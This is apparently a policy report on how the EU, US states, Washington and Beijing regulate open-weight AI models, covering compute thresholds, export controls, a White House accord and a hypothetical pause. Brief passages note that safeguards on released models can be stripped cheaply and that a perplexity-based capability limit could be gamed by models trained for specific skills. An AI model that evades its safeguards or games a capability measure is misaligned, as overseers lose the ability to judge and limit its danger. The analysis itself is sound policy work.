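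The Act doesn't require developers to release training data or code, so its test for open source is less strict than the Open Source Initiative's. But the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or make large users get a separate licence. OpenAI's gpt-oss, licensed under Apache 2.0, should qualify, while Ergo and Kimi K3 probably don't.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10 septillion (10²⁵) operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, keep the model secure and report serious incidents, even if it has published the weights.

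By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 38 septillion operations to train, well above the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released eighteen months later, was much more capable but took fewer than 6 septillion. A compute threshold may therefore miss followers unless the Commission intervenes.

Someone who fine-tunes a published model usually has no duties as a model provider. Under the guidelines, a modifier counts as a new provider only if the extra training took more than about a third of the computation behind the original. Cursor would easily pass that threshold if, as it said, three-quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 was its own, but a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals would fall far short. Yet the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's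 China committee, says people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could obey such an order by switching Claude off in Europe, but Moonshot could not recall copies of Kimi people had already downloaded. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They worry Meta, which sells advertising across Europe, more than they worry a Chinese start-up with no European office.

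A developer can try to stay out of Europe. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images excludes users based in the EU. When a developer clearly excludes the European market, the guidelines put its duties on any company that builds the model into a product sold there.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company secures its *unreleased* weights, so the law leaves the company free to publish them.

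New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

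California's and New York's laws don't depend on where a developer has its headquarters, and Illinois regulates the same class of company. In practice, a state can do little to a foreign firm that has no business or assets in America, but Alibaba has both. Moonshot might pass the revenue test, since American businesses spend about $2.8 billion a year on Kimi models, but it may not have used enough computation to be covered. Even GPT-5 used only about 60 septillion operations, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

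In California, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own work uses more than 100 septillion computing operations. New York's law follows California's closely, so a small firm that fine-tunes Kimi should fall outside both, and presumably outside Illinois's law too.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered frontier models and any model distilled from one using more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that brought it close to California's law. A rule on distillation could cover a developer that trains cheaply by copying another model, but regulators would have to prove the copying. Anthropic has found this difficult even with its own records of who used Claude.

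Illinois's audits could help with open weights. Before Meta publishes a model, an auditor could check whether Meta ran the tests it had promised, while Meta could still decide not to release it. After the weights are published, the auditor can examine only the copies that Meta runs itself.

### How a legal definition changes what companies publish

The European exemption gives developers a reason to be more open, but a law can demand so much openness that nobody tries to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game between two companies. A "generalist", such as Meta, has a model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). A "specialist" fine-tunes the model to performance α₁, and the two share the revenue.

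Before they start, the regulator announces the level of openness, θ, that counts as open-source. A generalist below that level pays a cost *p*, which could be a fine or the paperwork that open-source developers avoid. Opening the model also costs the generalist money, because it has to document the release and gives up fees. In return, its reputation improves and other people pay to run the model. The generalist stays closed if

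*p* < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁).

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from an open one, and *c* is the cost of running the model, each per unit of performance.

Qiu and colleagues use ε = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01 in one of their examples. For simplicity, we can also assume that the generalist gets all the revenue from a closed model (δ = 1), that fine-tuning adds nothing, and that performance is 1. Without a penalty, the generalist then earns 0.99 by staying closed. With θ at 0.5, it earns only 0.07 by meeting the definition, so it opens the model only if the penalty exceeds 0.92. If the model performs five times as well, the penalty must exceed 4.6. If performance stays at 1 but the regulator raises θ to 0.8, the generalist would lose money by complying, and a penalty above 0.99 drives the model off the market.

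For weak models, a well-chosen law can benefit both companies. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, the generalist would keep a model with a performance of 0.1 almost closed without a penalty. With one, it opens the model, the specialist improves it greatly, and both earn more. When performance is 1, a stricter definition mostly moves money from the generalist to the specialist. If the definition is too strict for the penalty, both companies earn less and the generalist doesn't open its model.

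In these terms, the EU's *p* is small for ordinary models and zero for models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the models are open or closed. The Act should therefore have little effect on whether Meta publishes its strongest models. European lawmakers may want that result because of safety risks, which the game leaves out, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The game also has only one generalist, so it can't show how Meta would respond if Moonshot published a better model.

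### From promoting open models to discouraging Chinese ones

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for "leading open models founded on American values". It left each developer to decide whether to publish weights, and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

A year later, the success of Moonshot's Kimi led U.S. officials to discuss how to keep Americans from using Chinese open models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a licence. It also describes a proposal to make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised them.

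These ideas stalled because other officials feared they would harm innovation, but several of those officials had left by July. The administration was then leaning towards procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public warnings, an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, and Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

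| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain countries | Law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Extends the Pentagon's ban to at least ten Chinese developers and to derivatives | Proposal, October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bars all federal agencies from restricted Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
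| Disclosure plan | Makes companies publish their use of Chinese models | Under discussion, November 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the existing ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes the two bills, neither of which had become law by mid-October. On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its defence bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Congress usually passes a defence act in December, so Section 1651 could still become law in some form. The FIREWALL Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

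Both bills would affect companies that have never dealt with a Chinese firm. Under the FIREWALL Act, an American company that builds an office program on Qwen could not sell that program to the federal government. Section 1651 covers models "substantially derived" from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation or merging, among other methods. Deciding how much retraining turns Qwen into a different model would be hard, and a buyer may not know to ask, as the launch of Composer 2 showed.

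In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear how much support it had or whether it would become a formal rule. Such a rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers.

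Disclosure takes little effort and would give customers and investigators useful information. It would also be awkward for the US government, because one of its websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. So far, American officials have not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its open models.

### Security, competition and protectionism

The case for restrictions draws on the experience with Huawei. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that small American phone companies kept buying Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model would be harder to remove than a radio mast, because people can rename it and build it into other products. The two committees fear that American businesses will come to depend on models whose developers answer to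 the Chinese government.

This argument combines several dangers that need different remedies. A company that runs Qwen on American computers doesn't send its customers' data to Alibaba. But Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, points out that hosting in America doesn't remove every risk. The model could still behave badly in some situations that ordinary tests miss, and closer testing would help with that. Dependence on Alibaba is a problem mainly when the company wants the next version.

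Restrictions on American customers would do the least to stop criminals. Attackers breached several South Korean financial institutions in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. A law against using DeepSeek in American offices would not have stopped them. Criminals could also misuse an American open-weight model of similar ability, which none of these measures would cover unless it was derived from a Chinese model.

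Open models also help keep the market competitive. Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, so a ban would remove most of the models those businesses now choose. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, the House Select Committee on China (2026) asks whether American strategy does enough to spare firms a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The joint report's first recommendation is to "build the American alternative".

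Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside government, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios that every few months, big AI companies or their allies brought officials a proposal to restrict open models.

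Sacks is probably right that closed developers would gain from a ban, but the security concerns could still be valid, and Nvidia and Meta also have commercial reasons to oppose one. Tech Policy Press takes a more sensible position. It opposes banning open models but also opposes exempting them from rules that reduce risk. A rule based on what a model can do would apply to both Ergo and Kimi, and would be much harder to use to protect American firms.

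### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right "chokepoints". Published weights are not one of them, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. A January 2025 rule on the weights of advanced models also excluded published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

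A closed model is much easier to control than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order worked at once because Anthropic held the only working copies, but it also cut off all American customers. The same order to Meta would have done almost nothing to restrict access to a model whose weights it had already published.

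Controls on chips take effect before a competitor has trained its model. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that good controls raise China's costs and delay its progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still built highly competitive open models, partly because better methods can replace some of the chips. Both can be right, since DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

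Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in another country over the internet. Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would tighten the rules on such rentals.

Sanctions for distillation would target the supply of training material. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April proposal that would direct the government to identify offenders and consider blacklisting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible. Sanctions might deter Alibaba, which has a large foreign business, more than a small laboratory that already buys its Claude transcripts through intermediaries.

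Some people want controls on publishing weights. Just Security objects that such controls would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The controls also couldn't stop Zhipu from publishing in Beijing. A separate Just Security essay says export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Extra time is still useful, as software makers found when they used Mythos Preview to repair their programs before GLM-5.3 came out.

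### What China's government says

In August 2025, China's State Council published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy. The Council wants Chinese open-source projects and tools to have international influence, and it encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and to count such work when assessing staff. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China published in July 2025, supports international open-source communities as a way to make AI easier for other countries to adopt.

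The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want cheap exports to create "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quote is good evidence that some people close to the state hope for dependence, but the State Council's document mentions influence and does not set dependence as a goal.

China regulates chatbots more tightly than published model weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Moonshot must therefore follow the measures when it runs Kimi for people in Shanghai, but they don't cover a copy running in Texas. However, a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products built on it.

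Beijing's support may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would achieve much of what Washington wants without a new U.S. law.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposal

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

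Two of the six companies, Meta and Nvidia, publish weights, so the arrangement isn't limited to closed developers. But the six don't include Amazon, which published Ergo two days before the announcement, or any Chinese company. The auditors' effect on open models will depend on whether they can examine a model before Meta or Nvidia publishes it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model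 that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

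That objection matters even more for open-weight followers. A developer that trains on Claude's answers might produce a model that is very good at programming or hacking but predicts ordinary text rather badly. Such a model could stay within a limit based on perplexity while being more dangerous than the limit was meant to allow. However, anyone can measure the perplexity of published weights, while outsiders need a closed developer's cooperation to check its figure.

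### If closed developers stop and others continue

Suppose all the closed developers stop improving their models for a year from 1 January 2027 but keep selling what they have. Open-weight developers outside the agreement are three to six months behind. The result depends on why they can follow so closely.

| What followers depend on | When they reach the limit | Where they are after a year |
|---|---|---|
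| Their own research and enough chips | April to July | 6 to 9 months of normal progress beyond it |
| Copying for half their speed beyond the limit | April to July | 3 to 4.5 months beyond it |
| Copying alone | April to July at the earliest | At the limit or just below |
| Scarce chips, with a fourfold shortage | The following January | At the limit |

If followers can keep advancing without the leaders, the agreement changes who leads but only briefly delays the technology. By the end of the year, anyone would be able to download the world's most capable model. That would be worse for oversight than if Anthropic or OpenAI reached that level first, because those companies could still withdraw their model.

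Followers that depend on distillation can keep copying until they reach the limit, since the best closed models remain on sale. After that they have nothing better to copy, and in the table's second row their speed halves, so six to nine months of work achieves only what 3 to 4.5 months did before. Closed developers could slow them before they reach the limit by restricting the best models to trusted customers or by blocking distillation more effectively. Followers would also have no new closed products to learn from.

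A shortage of chips works differently. Suppose a model at the limit needs *k* times as much computation as a follower has available, and better methods halve the requirement every six months. The follower must wait 6 × log₂(*k*) months, which is 12 months if *k* is 4. If it then doubled its computing power by smuggling or renting chips, *k* would fall to 2 and the wait to six months. The halving time is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a pause and chip controls would work better together than either alone.

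Chip controls don't limit Meta or Amazon, which have plenty of chips. But both are American companies that the US government can regulate, and Meta has joined the accord. An agreement would probably have to include every large American publisher of weights, because any company left out could replace the Chinese developers that the controls had slowed.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that a company with enough chips can follow closely without copying. Chinese developers have fewer chips and may rely more on copying, so they probably fall between the first two rows, with their smaller supply of chips slowing them further. If private tests measure the lag more accurately, or if the closed laboratories have much better unreleased models, followers would take a few months longer to reach the limit.

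Closed developers would come under financial pressure before then. Suppose again that the value of the work AI can do has been tripling each year. With a six-month lag, about 42% of that value is available only from closed models when the pause begins. That share falls to about 24% after three months and to zero after six. Customers could then get the same ability at open-weight prices, and every closed developer would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

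The proposal is more workable if each limit is short. Altman and Brockman would let laboratories continue once they have shown adequate safeguards. If that takes two months, followers three months behind would not overtake them. A laboratory that needs a year to make its model safe would face a much harder choice between finishing that work and keeping its lead. Governments could give it more time by tightening chip controls or by persuading Chinese developers to accept the same limit.

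Any agreement that includes open-weight developers should also set the limit for publishing a model lower than the limit for building one, following the principle Zhipu has accepted in its own framework. Zhipu could then build a model at the agreed limit and keep the weights private while others tested it.
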